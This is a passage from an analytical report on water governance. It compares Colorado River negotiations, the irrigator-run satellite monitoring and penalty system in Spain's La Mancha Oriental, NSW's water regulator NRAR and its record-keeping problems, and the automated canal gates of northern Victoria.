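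The Bureau consulted many tribes, and Burgum thanked all 30 for their feedback. The Bureau drew on tribal ideas for the Enhanced Coordination Alternative, and its model of the preferred plan includes a new way for tribes to store or exchange water. But the tribes still depended on others to decide which of their ideas were kept. A senior right may protect a tribe's water under a priority system without giving the tribe a say over the rules.

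### Why open modelling did not produce consent

The modelling let outsiders test rules with the government's own model and exposed a serious weakness in a plan that all seven states had been considering. It also showed that in the driest futures even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs. The evidence that people learned from the Web Tool is weaker and consists mostly of user numbers and the Bureau's own assessment.

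Borg could discard bad policies, but the states had to choose among the good ones, where improving one objective worsens another. Their hardest disagreement was over who should take the cuts, and neither Borg's objectives nor the 2023 Web Tool addressed it. Letting users divide the cuts would have made the dispute explicit, and might have revealed compromises that nobody had thought of.

Even that might not have been enough, because the states also disagree about their legal rights. Suppose the basin must give up 10 units of water. The Lower Basin expects a court to make it give up 6, and the Upper Basin expects to give up 1. If neither offers more than it expects to lose in court, they offer at most 7 units between them. If each adds one unit to avoid the cost of a lawsuit, they still offer only 9. A more accurate river model would not close the gap, because the two sides disagree about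 how a court would rule. The Bureau acknowledges that they hold different legal positions on how much water Lake Powell should release.

The Web Tool also gave its users no power over the decision, so Frey and colleagues' warning about suggestion boxes applies here. But the states also negotiated directly with the Bureau for years, so the tool's lack of formal power can't be the main reason they failed to agree. That lack of power mattered more for members of the public and for tribes without a seat at the talks.

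It is hard to judge how these models affected the talks, because we can't observe the same talks without them. The states reached agreement in 2007 with much simpler methods, but they had smaller cuts to divide. Agreement was also possible in 2026. The United States and Mexico signed a deal over their part of the river in September (Winslow, 2026, *U.S. and Mexico strike Colorado River deal*). The three Lower Basin states had also agreed how to divide the first 1.5 million acre-feet of cuts in 2027 and 2028, and the Bureau used their formula in its modelling. In late October, the Central Arizona Project was still negotiating an agreement with California and Nevada that would last through 2028. After 2028, the framework divides cuts by priority unless the users agree on something else.

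## La Mancha Oriental: satellite monitoring run by the irrigators

Officials cannot regularly inspect the roughly 10,000 private wells that draw on the aquifer under the plain of La Mancha in south-east Spain, whereas the Bureau of Reclamation controls the water leaving Lake Mead at a single dam. The farmers' own organisation instead estimates most farms' water use from satellite images. Software identifies the crops and adds up the water they should need. Staff check the results, and the organisation's irrigation jury decides on penalties for farms that use too much, so no program sets an allocation or a fine by itself.

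### A board founded under threat

The La Mancha Oriental aquifer covers about 10,000 square kilometres in the upper basin of the river Júcar and waters up to 125,000 hectares of cereals, vegetables, vines and nut trees. *The co-evolution of collective groundwater management* (Hoogesteger et al., 2025) traces how its users came to manage it. Intensive pumping began in the 1980s and reduced the groundwater that feeds the Júcar. After the droughts of the early 1990s, the public river basin authority threatened to declare the aquifer overexploited and impose strict controls on its users. Irrigators founded a central board in October 1994 to keep control themselves.

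The threat came with a government offer to legalise existing irrigation. In return, users promised to save water and stop converting new land to irrigation. A talk by the board's president, Molina Abellán (2019), in *Gestión de las Comunidades de Usuarios de aguas subterráneas para la sostenibilidad*, summarises this regional agreement of 1995.

Old satellite images helped settle who had a right to water. In Molina Abellán's examples, a field that was green in the summer of 1985 qualifies for 5,850 cubic metres per hectare a year, and one that was green in spring for 4,000. A field that first turned green in 2001 gets nothing. The images gave the board the clear list of users that Ostrom's first principle requires, but using them this way favoured those who had started pumping earliest. In *Remote Sensing-Based Water Accounting to Support Governance for Groundwater Management for Irrigation*,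 Calera, Garrido-Rubio and colleagues report around 95 per cent agreement on the resulting rights. Registration was still unfinished in 2023, according to the *Resolución de 30 de junio de 2023*, a notice in Spain's official gazette, the BOE.

Since 1998 the basin authority has issued annual pumping permits only through the board, so everyone who pumps has to join it. In 2023 about 10,000 farmers belonged, 1,858 of them as individual members and the rest through 178 water users' associations. Towns and industries belong too. The general assembly meets twice a year to vote on the accounts, the annual pumping plan, and new members of the board and the jury. According to Molina Abellán, the jury consists of a chair from the governing board, the board's secretary, and two members the assembly elects.

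The assembly has less freedom than this suggests, because the basin authority decides how much water can be pumped from the aquifer. Its rules for the 2024–25 season, in BOE's *Anuncio de la Confederación Hidrográfica del Júcar* (2024), cap pumping at 300 million cubic metres a year, falling to 275 million by the end of the current plan. They also set how much water each crop is counted as using. The authority gave the board ten days to object, and the board replied after two that it had no objections. The two sides may have settled everything beforehand, or the consultation may have been a formality.

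### One farm's year

Suppose a farmer has 40 hectares and an allocation of 160,000 cubic metres. By 31 December she has to choose between a water meter and the official crop figures, and she chooses the crop figures. By the end of March she sends the board a plan of what she will grow in each field. The figures per hectare come from the authority's table for 2024–25.

| Crop | Hectares | Cubic metres per hectare | Total |
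|---|---|---|---|
| Long-season maize | 10 | 7,000 | 70,000 |
| Barley | 30 | 2,600 | 78,000 |
| Whole farm | 40 | | 148,000 |

The plan is 12,000 cubic metres below her allocation, so the board approves it.

From then on, staff follow her fields with a program called SpiderWebGIS, which uses images from the Landsat 8 and Sentinel-2 satellites. Leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, which the human eye can't see. The program combines the two in a greenness index:

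greenness = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

A dense crop that reflects 45 per cent of the near-infrared light and 5 per cent of the red scores 0.8. Bare soil that reflects 25 and 20 per cent scores about 0.1. The program takes a reading for every plot at least once every five days, and the readings form a curve over the season. Barley turns green in spring and is dry by early summer, when maize is just filling out. Researchers established the typical curve for each crop through fieldwork, and staff compare the readings from the farmer's fields with these curves.

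In August, ten of her barley hectares turn green again because she has planted short-season sunflowers after the harvest. The sunflowers count for 3,600 cubic metres per hectare, so her total rises by 36,000 to 184,000 cubic metres, which is 24,000 (15 per cent) above her allocation. Calera and colleagues show a real case from 2016, in which several crops were grown one after another on a plot with permission for only one.

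Staff first ask her to explain, by telephone, at the office or during a visit to the farm. If she had planted only 3 hectares of sunflowers, her total would have been 158,800, and staff would have corrected the record without a penalty. Because she has exceeded her allocation, she has to appear before the jury. Staff present the greenness curves, maps of her fields, photographs and the official crop figures.

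She can answer with her own evidence, but some defences are hard to make, such as the claim that the sunflowers lived on rain. The images can show that something grew there, and under the authority's rules, a crop on land with working irrigation equipment counts as irrigated unless the farmer asked the authority to seal the equipment before sowing.

If the jury finds against her, she receives a fine and a cut in next year's water. Fines start at 600 euros for a mild excess, rise to 6,000 for a severe one and can reach 80,000 for the worst. The cut equals the excess plus 10 per cent of it, so she loses 26,400 cubic metres and has 133,600 left. Without the fine, overuse would work like a loan of water at 10 per cent interest, which some farmers might take in a year of high prices. The fine has to make overuse unprofitable, but it needn't be large, because the satellites cover every field.

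A farmer who rejects the jury's penalty faces the basin authority, which can fine her up to 10,000 euros for a mild excess and between 500,000 and a million for a very severe one. It can also charge 0.12 euros for each cubic metre of excess, or 2,880 euros in this example. Hoogesteger and colleagues report that the authority receives very few cases and has never had to take a user to court. Farmers may find the jury fair, but one who thinks it has made a mistake also has good reason to pay the 600 euros without objecting. She can challenge the authority's annual rules more safely. She has one month to ask its president to reconsider them, or two months to go to an administrative court.

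### Why farmers accept the images

Farmers did not trust the system at first. Some challenged the board's decisions, and staff went to the fields with them to compare the images with the crops. The volume of water involved in penalties peaked at 7.03 million cubic metres in 2002 and has stayed below 0.6 million since 2008. "They have learned that they cannot fool the system", one technician told Hoogesteger and colleagues. Most interviewees also thought it important that fellow irrigators judge each case under rules the assembly has approved.

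The monitors answer to the users, as in most of the successful groups that Cox and colleagues reviewed. The staff work for a board that the farmers elect, although the basin authority pays up to 130,000 euros a year towards the monitoring and registration work. Farmers here don't have to watch each other, as irrigators on Valencia's open canals do, or report their neighbours.

The evidence of trust comes from 21 interviews with farmers, board staff, officials and researchers. Hoogesteger's team started with contacts at the University of Castilla-La Mancha and asked them to suggest others, a method that could easily miss farmers who resented losing a case. Two of the co-authors work at the university and helped to develop the satellite tools. The fall in penalties is better evidence that farmers comply, but it can't show whether they do so because they think the rules are fair or because they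 expect to be caught.

Most farmers choose the crop figures over a meter because the figures let them pump more in hot, dry years. Suppose a hot summer raises the water needs of the farmer's maize from 7,000 to 8,000 cubic metres per hectare. She pumps 80,000 for her ten hectares, but the board still counts 70,000. A neighbour with a meter would have to count all 80,000. The satellite monitoring therefore limits what farmers grow and on how much land, but not how much they pump. A farmer who waters her maize sparingly gets no credit unless she has a meter.

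Letting farmers choose between the crop table and a meter could also bias the board's total. Farmers who need more water than the official figure, such as those on sandy soil, gain from the crop table, while those who need less gain from a meter. If farmers choose accordingly, the total will be lower than actual pumping. Calera and colleagues, who describe both methods, acknowledge that nobody had compared the methods' performance in detail.

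Meters break, farmers can tamper with them, and inspectors need permission to enter private land. The basin authority uses the crop figures to check the meters. If a reading differs greatly from the crop estimate, the authority can demand a technical report and the farm's electricity records. If the difference remains unexplained, it can use the crop figures instead of the meter readings for that farm. BOE's *Corrección de errores de la Resolución de Confederación Hidrográfica del Júcar* (2025) adds a requirement that metered farms send in their readings electronically, and the authority will use the crop figures for any that don't.

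### The Supreme Court ruling of 2012

Some disputes over satellite evidence reached the courts. According to Calera and colleagues, Spain's Supreme Court set out in May 2012 the requirements a classification of satellite images must meet to count as evidence, and cited the La Mancha mapping project as a reference. They mention the ruling in connection with disagreements over water rights, not the jury's fines.

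The board had been using the images to penalise farmers since 2000, and penalties had already fallen to their present low level by 2008, so the ruling can't explain why farmers began to comply. It probably did more to secure the system afterwards. A farmer in court can no longer rely on the argument that satellite images are not evidence, and has to show that the mapping was done badly or that she was growing a different crop. The ruling also makes it less likely that one lost case would undo the board's whole method.

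### What happened to the aquifer

Farms pumped an average of 380 million cubic metres a year from 2000 to 2006 and 296 million from 2007 to 2023, a fall of 22 per cent. These figures are based mostly on crop estimates, so they have the weaknesses described above.

The board's monitoring accounts for only part of the fall of 84 million cubic metres. Since 2001 some farms have received river water instead of groundwater, up to 35 million cubic metres a year. The state also paid farmers about 18 million euros to leave 27 million cubic metres in the ground in 2007 and 51 million in 2008. Averaged over the 17 years to 2023, those purchases come to less than 5 million cubic metres a year. Together the two measures explain at most 40 million cubic metres of the fall, which leaves at least 44 million for other causes. These include the board's controls and the lower limits the authority set during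 the drought of 2005 to 2008. Changes in crop prices and farm subsidies may also have contributed.

The offences that the jury punished involved at most 7 million cubic metres a year, so stopping them can't have saved much water directly. The monitoring probably matters more because it makes lower limits effective. If the authority cuts every allocation by a tenth and farmers know that the board checks every field, most will plant less.

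Water levels in observation wells provide a check that does not depend on crop figures. They generally fell between 1995 and 2010, then held steady until 2023. The years up to 2013 were exceptionally wet in the neighbouring aquifer, so rain probably helped steady them at first.

The aquifer's water level has stopped falling but has not recovered. Pumping gradually rose again to an average of 312 million cubic metres a year over the study's most recent five years, just under the estimated natural recharge of 320 million and above the basin authority's target of 300 million for 2021. Confederación Hidrográfica del Júcar's *Actividad de la Oficina de Planificación Hidrológica 2025*, the authority's own account of its planning work, reports that the authority was still drafting a plan to make pumping sustainable.

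BOE's *Resolución de 1 de junio de 2026* (2026) describes works, budgeted at about 76 million euros, that will replace another 35 million cubic metres of pumping with water from the Júcar on some 9,000 hectares. This relieves the aquifer but takes more from the river, which also supplies the Acequia Real near Valencia.

### Vines and nut trees

Pumping has risen because summers are hotter and because vines, almonds and pistachios have spread, from about 1,000 hectares in 2000 to 41,000 in 2023. Satellites can easily tell maize from barley, but they have trouble telling irrigated almond trees from rain-fed ones. Hoogesteger and colleagues report that the board controls these crops with meters because the satellite data are not accurate enough to support a legally defensible penalty. The board has therefore had to return to meters, which most of its farmers avoid, on about a third of the irrigated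 land.

The authority's table for 2024–25 nevertheless uses greenness to set how much water is counted for nut and olive trees. An orchard with a reading between 0.40 and 0.45 is counted at 3,250 cubic metres per hectare, and one between 0.45 and 0.50 at 3,750. On 20 hectares, a rise from 0.44 to 0.46, which weeds between the rows could cause, adds 10,000 cubic metres to the farmer's account.

In 2025 the authority signed a new agreement with the university that includes machine learning, partly to improve the identification of irrigated trees. A farmer can compare a greenness curve with her memory of when she sowed and harvested. A learning system may well be more accurate, but she would find it harder to dispute a classification that combines many measurements in ways the board's staff can't explain to her.

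### La Mancha Occidental

*Sticks and Carrots* (Closas, Molle and Hernández-Mora, 2017) describes how the Guadiana basin authority failed to control pumping from the neighbouring aquifer to the west, even though it used remote sensing, crop tables and meters, much like the tools in La Mancha Oriental.

The state acted first in La Mancha Occidental. It provisionally declared the aquifer overexploited in 1987 and imposed quotas in 1991. From 1994 it allowed 2,000 cubic metres per hectare for most crops, so a 40-hectare farm could use 80,000 cubic metres, half of what the invented farm in La Mancha Oriental receives. Some farmers who had just bought machinery for maize could no longer water the crop. Many drilled illegal wells. By one estimate the aquifer had nearly 40,000 wells in 2008, of which the authority had registered 17,000. The authority had four river agents to patrol 5,500 square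 kilometres, and police went with them when they sealed a well.

Payments to farmers did not solve the problem either. A programme with European funding compensated farmers who halved their water use, but it measured the reduction from an old figure of 4,200 cubic metres per hectare. After 1994 it was paying them to use 2,100 when the legal limit was 2,000. Between 2006 and 2009 the state spent almost 66 million euros buying water rights and passed most of them on to farmers with unauthorised wells. The environmental group WWF found that 83 per cent of the rights the state bought had not been in use for five years.

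Farmers in La Mancha Occidental also had organisations. The law required them to form a general community of users, which took nine years to set up while rival leaders fought over it. Farm unions took over many of the local groups and used them to seek subsidies. Members often knew who was pumping too much but rarely told the authority. Closas and colleagues attributed the rise in water levels after 2009 mostly to exceptional rain.

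Both aquifers had similar technology, so the contrast suggests that the organisation behind it made the difference. Farmers in La Mancha Oriental formed their board before the state imposed quotas, and they could see from the neighbouring aquifer what would happen if they didn't. In return, their existing irrigation was legalised, so most could lose rights by cheating. In La Mancha Occidental, limits applied only to registered wells, so registering meant accepting a cut in water use.

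Two other differences made the task easier in the east. Pumping in La Mancha Occidental had reached over 650 million cubic metres a year, against natural recharge of about 230 million, so farmers there needed to cut it by almost two-thirds, compared with roughly a fifth in La Mancha Oriental. Farms in the east are also larger. Individual members of the eastern board averaged 59 hectares of irrigated land in 2018, while the average irrigated farm in the west had about 9. A board can reach agreement more easily with fewer, larger farms that each give up less. Comparing the two areas therefore can't separate these advantages from the effect of the board itself.

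La Mancha Oriental is also only partly a new test of Ostrom's principles because, according to SES Library, Cox and colleagues had already drawn on research about it covering 1975 to 2000. The satellite-based penalties came after that period, so the fall in offences is new evidence.

Users in part of La Mancha Occidental now elect their own water jury, according to a notice in the BOE (2026). Its ability to do what the eastern jury does will depend partly on whether farmers there accept the evidence. *Can Enhanced Information Systems and Citizen Science Improve Groundwater Governance?* (Sanchis-Ibor, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) reports on a phone app for sharing pumping data, which the researchers offered to users of three other aquifers. In Requena-Utiel, in the same river basin as La Mancha Oriental, an existing users' board liked the idea so much that it built its own version, and by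 2023 the farms reporting through it accounted for 75 per cent of estimated pumping. Small farmers in the Portuguese case tended to see the data as a threat. Farmers in Ain Timguenay, in Morocco, had no users' organisation when the project began, and they declined to use the app until they knew who would see their figures and what would be done with them.

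## New South Wales: satellite monitoring run by the state

The Australian state of New South Wales also uses satellite images to find farms that take too much water. A state agency, the Natural Resources Access Regulator (NRAR), runs the monitoring, investigates cases and chooses most of the penalties, whereas irrigators in La Mancha Oriental elect a jury to judge cases. Software analyses the images and flags farms whose water use looks unusual. Staff decide how to respond, and the most serious cases go to court.

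### The 2017 allegations

In July 2017 the television programme *Four Corners* alleged that irrigators were stealing water and tampering with meters while officials failed to enforce the law. The state government appointed an investigator, Ken Matthews, who found that weak enforcement had damaged public trust and that some groups had special access to officials. He recommended an independent regulator and a policy of "no meter, no pump". Parliament created the Natural Resources Access Regulator (NRAR) that November and it started work in April 2018, according to the Audit Office of NSW's report *Water management and regulation in NSW* (2026).

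The state's anti-corruption commission found no corrupt conduct, but it concluded in 2020 that officials had put irrigators' rights ahead of other people's in many of the matters it examined. NRAR therefore needed protection from both irrigators and politicians. It has its own board, which the water minister may direct only in general terms, not on particular cases. NRAR must publish these directions, but it did not put those of 2018 and 2021 on its website until December 2025.

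NRAR is less separate from the state's water department. The department employs NRAR's chief, and for part of 2025 the chief reported to the official in charge of the department's environmental water, which NRAR regulates. Since July 2025, the chief has reported to the head of the department, who has no power over investigations or prosecutions.

NRAR had 44.8 million Australian dollars to spend in 2024–25. Between 2019 and 2025, about 15 per cent of its money came from water users' fees and the rest from the state and federal governments. The Auditor-General thinks this funding mix makes irrigators less likely to gain influence over the regulator. But about a quarter of the money was temporary state funding, so NRAR still depends on the cabinet's goodwill.

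### From satellite image to penalty

NRAR can't visit every farm. AAP's *Water breach fines ramp up with one state most thirsty* reports 285 inspections over one spring and summer, in a state with 39,000 water licences. At that rate, inspecting each licence once would take about 68 years.

Satellite images help staff choose where to investigate. TERN, a research network that supplies environmental data, uses the images to estimate how much water evaporates from the soil and through the leaves of plants. NRAR subtracts the rainfall and uses a map of vegetation to help identify the irrigated land. Suppose 100 hectares of cotton lose 900 millimetres of water in a season with 300 millimetres of rain. The other 600 millimetres probably came from irrigation, which over 100 hectares is 600 megalitres (a megalitre is 1,000 cubic metres). If the farm's meter recorded only 350 megalitres, 250 megalitres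 are unexplained.

The farmer may have an innocent explanation, such as soil that was already wet when he planted or water that he stored lawfully the year before. So staff compare the estimate with his licences, meter readings and water account.

Staff also watch farm dams, particularly when landholders can capture floodwater spreading across the plains. New England Times' *NRAR uses satellites to watch for illegal floodplain harvesting* (2024) describes how analysts compare images of the dams with local rainfall and each licence's conditions. NSW DCCEEW's *Remote assessment of water take* explains that the water department turns an image into a volume using a storage curve, which relates a dam's surface area to the amount of water it holds. If a dam's surface grows from 20 to 30 hectares, for example, its curve might show that 300 megalitres have flowed in. The curve can't show whether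 the water came from a flood, a river pump or a bore.

An earlier trial by the Murray-Darling Basin Authority, a federal body, shows why the checks matter. Its staff noticed an odd change in a dam's level during a ban on pumping and alerted the state. Government Career's *MDBA does satellite sweep* reports that the irrigator had filled the dam before the ban and had the records to prove it. An official involved said images alone would not be enough to take to court.

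NRAR assigns no decision to machine learning in its own documents. Its *Regulatory Policy* (2025) describes satellite imagery and data analysis but never mentions machine learning. Haizea, a company that says NRAR has used its technology, describes a modest role for AI in a sales page titled *Water license compliance monitoring in NSW*. There, AI removes atmospheric interference and noise from the images before the system compares crop water use with meter readings. A sales page is weak evidence of what NRAR runs today. NRAR does not explain in its policy how the analysis ranks farms, although the ranking influences who gets investigated.

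Each case starts with a report of suspicious activity. Since 2022, NRAR's own analysts and officers have supplied more of these reports than the public has. Staff sort the reports by urgency and likely harm, and keep the minor ones on file to look for patterns. In serious cases, investigators check the records and then contact the farmer, usually arranging a visit in advance. They can enter land, but not homes, without a warrant, and can require people to answer questions. If harm is continuing, NRAR can order the farmer to stop before the investigation ends.

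The investigator then recommends a response. The table shows who makes the decision.

| Response | Typical case | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory or warning letter | Suspected or minor breach | Team leader or manager |
| Official caution, fine or order to fix the problem | Breach too serious for a letter but not for court | Manager |
| Charge of one to five times the value of the water, or loss of up to five times the volume | Unlawful taking of water | Director, advised by an enforcement committee |
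| Suspension or cancellation of a licence | Serious harm or repeated offences | Director, advised by the committee |
| Binding agreement to repair the harm | Offender offers to make amends | Chief or directors, advised by the committee |
| Criminal or civil court case | Serious breach | Board decides whether to sue, court decides the outcome |

These sanctions are graduated, in line with Ostrom's fifth principle. Staff are supposed to choose among them by weighing the harm, how much the person was to blame, the person's attitude to the rules and the public interest.

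Farmers can appeal against most penalties to the Land and Environment Court within 28 days. They can dispute a fine in the Local Court, or ask for a review by senior staff who had no part in the decision. A neighbour who thinks NRAR should have investigated can complain to the state Ombudsman.

### Overuse, fines and the new civil penalties

Green Career's *Thirst exposed in NRAR sweep* describes a satellite audit that found over 100 cases of farms taking more water than their entitlement, 13 of which merited serious enforcement action. NRAR attributed the result to better detection rather than more offending. The count doesn't measure how common overuse is, because staff use the satellite data to target the most likely offenders.

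One irrigator overdrew a groundwater account by 2,280 megalitres over about two years, partly during a severe drought. The irrigator was charged for the water, had to go without the same amount the following year, and paid 125,000 dollars for NRAR's costs and 80,000 for a community project. Those two payments come to about 90 dollars a megalitre. If water was worth over 90 dollars a megalitre more during the drought than in the year of repayment, the offence could still have been profitable. As in La Mancha Oriental, making an offender return the water does little to deter overuse without a further penalty.

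NRAR's *Our story* counts more than 3,200 enforcement actions in eight years. By March 2026 the regulator had started 48 prosecutions, which led to 130 convictions. Most investigations end much more mildly, most often with an advisory letter. AAP reports that fines rose about 70 per cent from one spring and summer to the next, from 26 to 44. Inspections rose from 171 to 285, so there were about 15 fines per 100 inspections in both periods. Fines therefore probably rose because there were more inspections, not because there was more offending.

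Parliament toughened penalties for water theft in November 2025. The NSW Government's *Tough new enforcement powers to crack down on water theft* puts the new maximum civil penalties at almost 10 million dollars for companies and almost 5 million for individuals. The criminal maximums were about 2 million and 500,000 respectively. NRAR has been able to seek the civil penalties since 1 January 2026.

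The new law also makes cases easier to prove. NRAR had lost several prosecutions because it could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case it only has to show that the offence probably happened. Judges don't decide by percentages, but if satellite images, pump records and witnesses together made it 80 per cent likely that a farmer took too much, that might well be enough in a civil case, though not in a criminal one. There would still be a one in five chance that the farmer was innocent, so the quality of the records matters more than before.

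### Errors in official records

To show that someone has taken too much water, NRAR must match a measurement with a licence. WaterNSW, the state-owned company that runs the dams, keeps most of the records, and some of its computer systems are older than the company. These were designed to manage water accounts, not to provide evidence for a court. The Auditor-General reported in June 2026 that the records contain wrong pump locations and outdated addresses, and that links between pumps and licences are missing. In 2023, WaterNSW added missing land-parcel details to over 11,000 records.

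Suppose a farmer has two licences, each for 300 megalitres, and one pump that may draw on both. He pumps 500 megalitres, which is 100 below his combined limit. If the register links the pump to only one licence, he appears to have taken 200 too much. A perfectly accurate satellite estimate of his water use would not correct this mistake and might seem to confirm it.

Most licensing arrangements are simple, but about 5 per cent involve several licences or several people entitled to use them. The department says these may account for as much as 67 per cent of the water taken. WaterNSW uses fixed rules to match 94 per cent of transactions with licences, and its staff match the rest by hand. The department has been planning a trial in which licence holders would declare how much they took under each licence.

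Bad records can also help offenders avoid penalties. Problems with data have ended some investigations early and caused some prosecutions to fail or NRAR to withdraw them. By November 2025, WaterNSW still had not deducted the floodwater that licence holders captured in April 2024 from their accounts. Delays like this let some users order more water than they had left. NRAR estimated that about 6 per cent of accounts were overdrawn in 2021–22, by more than 40,000 megalitres in total.

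Some old licence conditions are impossible to check afterwards. One kind allows pumping only when the river reaches a nail in a tree, and another only when water is visibly flowing in a creek elsewhere. A farmer can easily follow the first rule, and a neighbour could check it on the day, but an investigator can't check it a month later. WaterNSW amended about 700 approvals with problematic conditions in early 2025, then paused the work that May because of changes to its funding and organisation.

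The errors persist partly because three agencies share responsibility. The department makes the rules, NRAR enforces them and WaterNSW keeps most of the records. When NRAR's officers find a wrong address, they can't correct it in WaterNSW's system. The agencies cite privacy law, but the Auditor-General could not see why the law's exemptions for enforcement did not apply. A farmer who appeals can get a fine cancelled, but that does not by itself correct the record that led to it. In Bovens's terms, NRAR has to justify the fine to a court, but farmers have no easily accessible forum where WaterNSW must answer for the faulty record.

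### Breaches by people who misunderstood the rules

NRAR says most breaches happen because people misunderstand complex water laws. Offenders have a reason to claim they misunderstood, so the real share may be lower. But the Auditor-General found that officials were confused too.

A landholder whose property borders a river may take water for livestock and household use without a licence or a meter. A landholder without direct access needs a licence to take water for the same uses, and the metering rules then apply. Neither may use the water for commercial crops. Some farmers think they should be allowed to use it for spraying weeds, and when NRAR publicised one such case in 2025, the comments showed how uncertain people were about the rules.

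Auditors found that staff from different agencies gave farmers inconsistent advice about meters, logbooks and the meaning of licence conditions. In 2023 WaterNSW told its staff to give only general advice. NRAR is supposed to explain how to comply, but some users said they were reluctant to ask because the regulator might punish them for what they revealed. Some small users bought meters that a later rule change made unnecessary.

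Government bodies have had the same problem. State law does not define what it means to "take" water. In August 2025 the federal agency that holds water for the environment stopped all its releases because it was unsure how to account for water moving between different kinds of river. The state changed its regulations within weeks, but some releases were still on hold in February 2026.

A larger fine can't deter a farmer who doesn't know he is breaking a rule. The department nevertheless briefed only selected groups on the 2025 law, without asking for their views, on the grounds that most changes would affect only people who set out to break water laws. That is hard to reconcile with NRAR's account of why people break those laws.

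### Penalties without recorded reasons

The Auditor-General also examined whether NRAR treats similar cases alike and fits the penalty to the offence. NRAR's written policies were good, but its records could not show that staff followed them.

Auditors read 60 investigation reports that ended in an order requiring the farmer to do something, such as remove a dam. Investigators had rated only 13 of these cases as highly serious. Eight reports did not assess how serious the breach was, 12 did not assess its impact and 10 did not assess blame. Such orders can be expensive, but the auditors found little sign that investigators had considered the cost to the farmer.

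They found similar gaps in 25 reports that ended in an official caution, which spares the offender a fine. Investigators are supposed to give a reason from the Attorney-General's guidelines, but only 11 of the reports contained anything resembling one. Eight of the cautions went to local councils, and five of those had no recorded justification. A farmer fined for a similar offence might suspect that NRAR goes easier on public bodies, and NRAR would have little evidence in its files to show otherwise.

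Outcomes also differed by region. In the south of the Murray-Darling Basin, 54 per cent of cases of unlawfully taking water ended in a fine or caution, compared with 33 per cent in the north and 28 per cent on the coast. The difference may be fair, because the offences may have differed too, and the overall mix of responses was broadly similar across regions. But three regional teams handle the cases with little contact between them, and nobody routinely checks whether they judge minor cases the same way.

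NRAR's published figures are inconsistent even for basic counts. For 2023–24, its annual progress report listed 127 orders, while its website listed 231. The report listed 76 warnings and cautions, and the website listed 237. The auditors saw no intent to mislead. They also could not establish how long investigations usually take.

A farmer, a court or parliament would therefore struggle to find out whether NRAR's penalties are fair. The auditors did not judge the merits of individual cases, and none of this proves that the penalties are unfair.

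### Remedies and public confidence

The agencies told the auditors about several remedies already under way. NRAR began work in 2025 on a matrix that links an investigator's findings to suitable penalties. In March 2026 it approved a project, costing about 2.3 million dollars, to repair its data by June 2027. NRAR conceded in the plan that it "cannot currently demonstrate its regulatory effectiveness with confidence".

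The three agencies also have a joint plan, costing about 44 million dollars, to improve the water records. WaterNSW has promised to borrow the money, but its managers still have to approve the spending, and the plan competes with dams and other works for funding. None of the agencies had properly planned for what to do if the money didn't arrive. The Auditor-General asked NRAR to review its decisions on penalties by December 2026 and asked all three agencies to fix their data problems by June 2027.

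Farmers in the north-west of the state saw the report as evidence of over-regulation and hoped it would help their campaign for reform, according to NBN News' *Independent audit finds flaws in NSW water management* (2026). But many of the report's findings support stricter enforcement, since poor records have let some offenders escape.

Surveys that NRAR cites are more favourable. Community confidence that someone is enforcing the water laws rose from 56 to 77 per cent over NRAR's first eight years, which shows that the public has noticed the enforcement. On a separate question, 83 per cent of licence holders now say that breaking the rules is never acceptable, though their answers may not reflect their real views. Neither result shows whether irrigators think NRAR's penalties are fair.

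The share of large users who meet the metering rules has risen from zero to 69 per cent since the rules came in. NRAR also checked a group of past offenders and found only 5 per cent still breaking the rules. However, it left out 48 per cent of the people it had meant to check because other teams were still dealing with them, and those may well have been the harder cases.

### Many users, far apart and unequal in power

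Neighbours who share a canal, as in Valencia, can watch each other, but neighbours can't monitor a whole state with 58,000 kilometres of rivers. A town that runs short may be hundreds of kilometres downstream of the farm that took the water, and may never learn which farm it was. Satellite images can reveal a suspicious dam even if nobody nearby dares to report it.

An independent agency also helps when some users are much more powerful than others. If irrigators elected the judges, a valley's largest farms might dominate the vote, and towns, Aboriginal communities and people downstream might have no vote. The 2017 allegations show that state control doesn't always prevent favouritism either. NRAR added some distance between the regulator and the people it regulates. It has taken action against mining companies as well as farmers, but it has been slower to help people with less influence.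 It made Aboriginal cultural and spiritual water a priority in 2021 but had no detailed plan for it until 2025.

Irrigators have little part in this. WaterNSW consults them through advisory groups in 12 valleys, and NRAR presents its priorities there, but the groups do not vote on rules or judge cases. NRAR does not settle disputes between neighbours and suggests they get legal advice. Ostrom's principles include cheap local hearings, which might be especially useful here because so many breaches begin as misunderstandings. A panel of local irrigators could explain a condition about a nail in a tree, or tell an investigator that two farms share a pump. The panel could advise NRAR without deciding penalties, to prevent the largest farms from dominating.

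Users can hold the state to account in court. In 2025 six irrigators in the Border Rivers region challenged the department's decisions on licences for capturing floodwater. The Land and Environment Court found that the department had not followed the required process and effectively overturned six licences. Unlike a court hearing one case, the Auditor-General can examine the whole system, but can only make recommendations.

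It is unclear whether the rivers and aquifers are better off. The department has not evaluated the combined environmental, social and economic effects of the reforms since 2017. There is also a large gap in the evidence on floodwater, because landholders captured it for decades without licences or meters. New England Times' *NSW floodplain harvesting audit begins* (2026) reported in August that only 58 per cent of floodwater storages complied with the rules in June. According to the article, a new audit will examine whether the figures for how much water they take are reliable.

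## Northern Victoria and Minqin: canals and pumps run by software

New South Wales uses satellites to look for illegal water use after it has happened. In two other places, machines control the water before it reaches the field. Across the border in northern Victoria's Goulburn-Murray district, motorised gates open when a farmer's water order is due to start and close when it ends. In Minqin county, in north-west China, farmers start their pumps with a card tied to a quota, and the machine can stop the pump when the quota runs out.

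Neither system depends on machine learning. The Australian gates follow control formulas that engineers tune, and the card meters in Minqin mainly count water use. In both places, a public authority sets the water limits that the machines apply.

### From an order to an open gate

Goulburn-Murray Water, a state-owned corporation, serves more than 14,000 irrigation customers, according to the Victorian Government. Its automated channels use Total Channel Control, a system that the company Rubicon developed with the University of Melbourne. The paper *Total Channel Control*, by Mareels, Ooi and colleagues, describes how the system handles a water order. Two of the four authors worked for Rubicon.

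A farmer requests a flow rate, a start time and a duration in hours. A central program checks whether the channel can carry that flow on top of everyone else's. If it can, the program sends the order to the farm's gate and to the gates upstream. If it can't, the program offers another time, which the farmer can accept or refuse. Apart from an emergency override, the farmer has no direct control over the gate.

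Automation lets farmers order water at shorter notice. Mareels and colleagues report that farmers used to irrigate about once a fortnight, and that after automation they placed smaller, more frequent orders to suit the state of the crop. They say an authority might require as little as an hour's notice. But Goulburn-Murray Water's *Terms for Delivery of Water (Conditions Determination)* (2015) requires 48 hours for most gravity-fed outlets, though sometimes less, and only 15 minutes to change an order.

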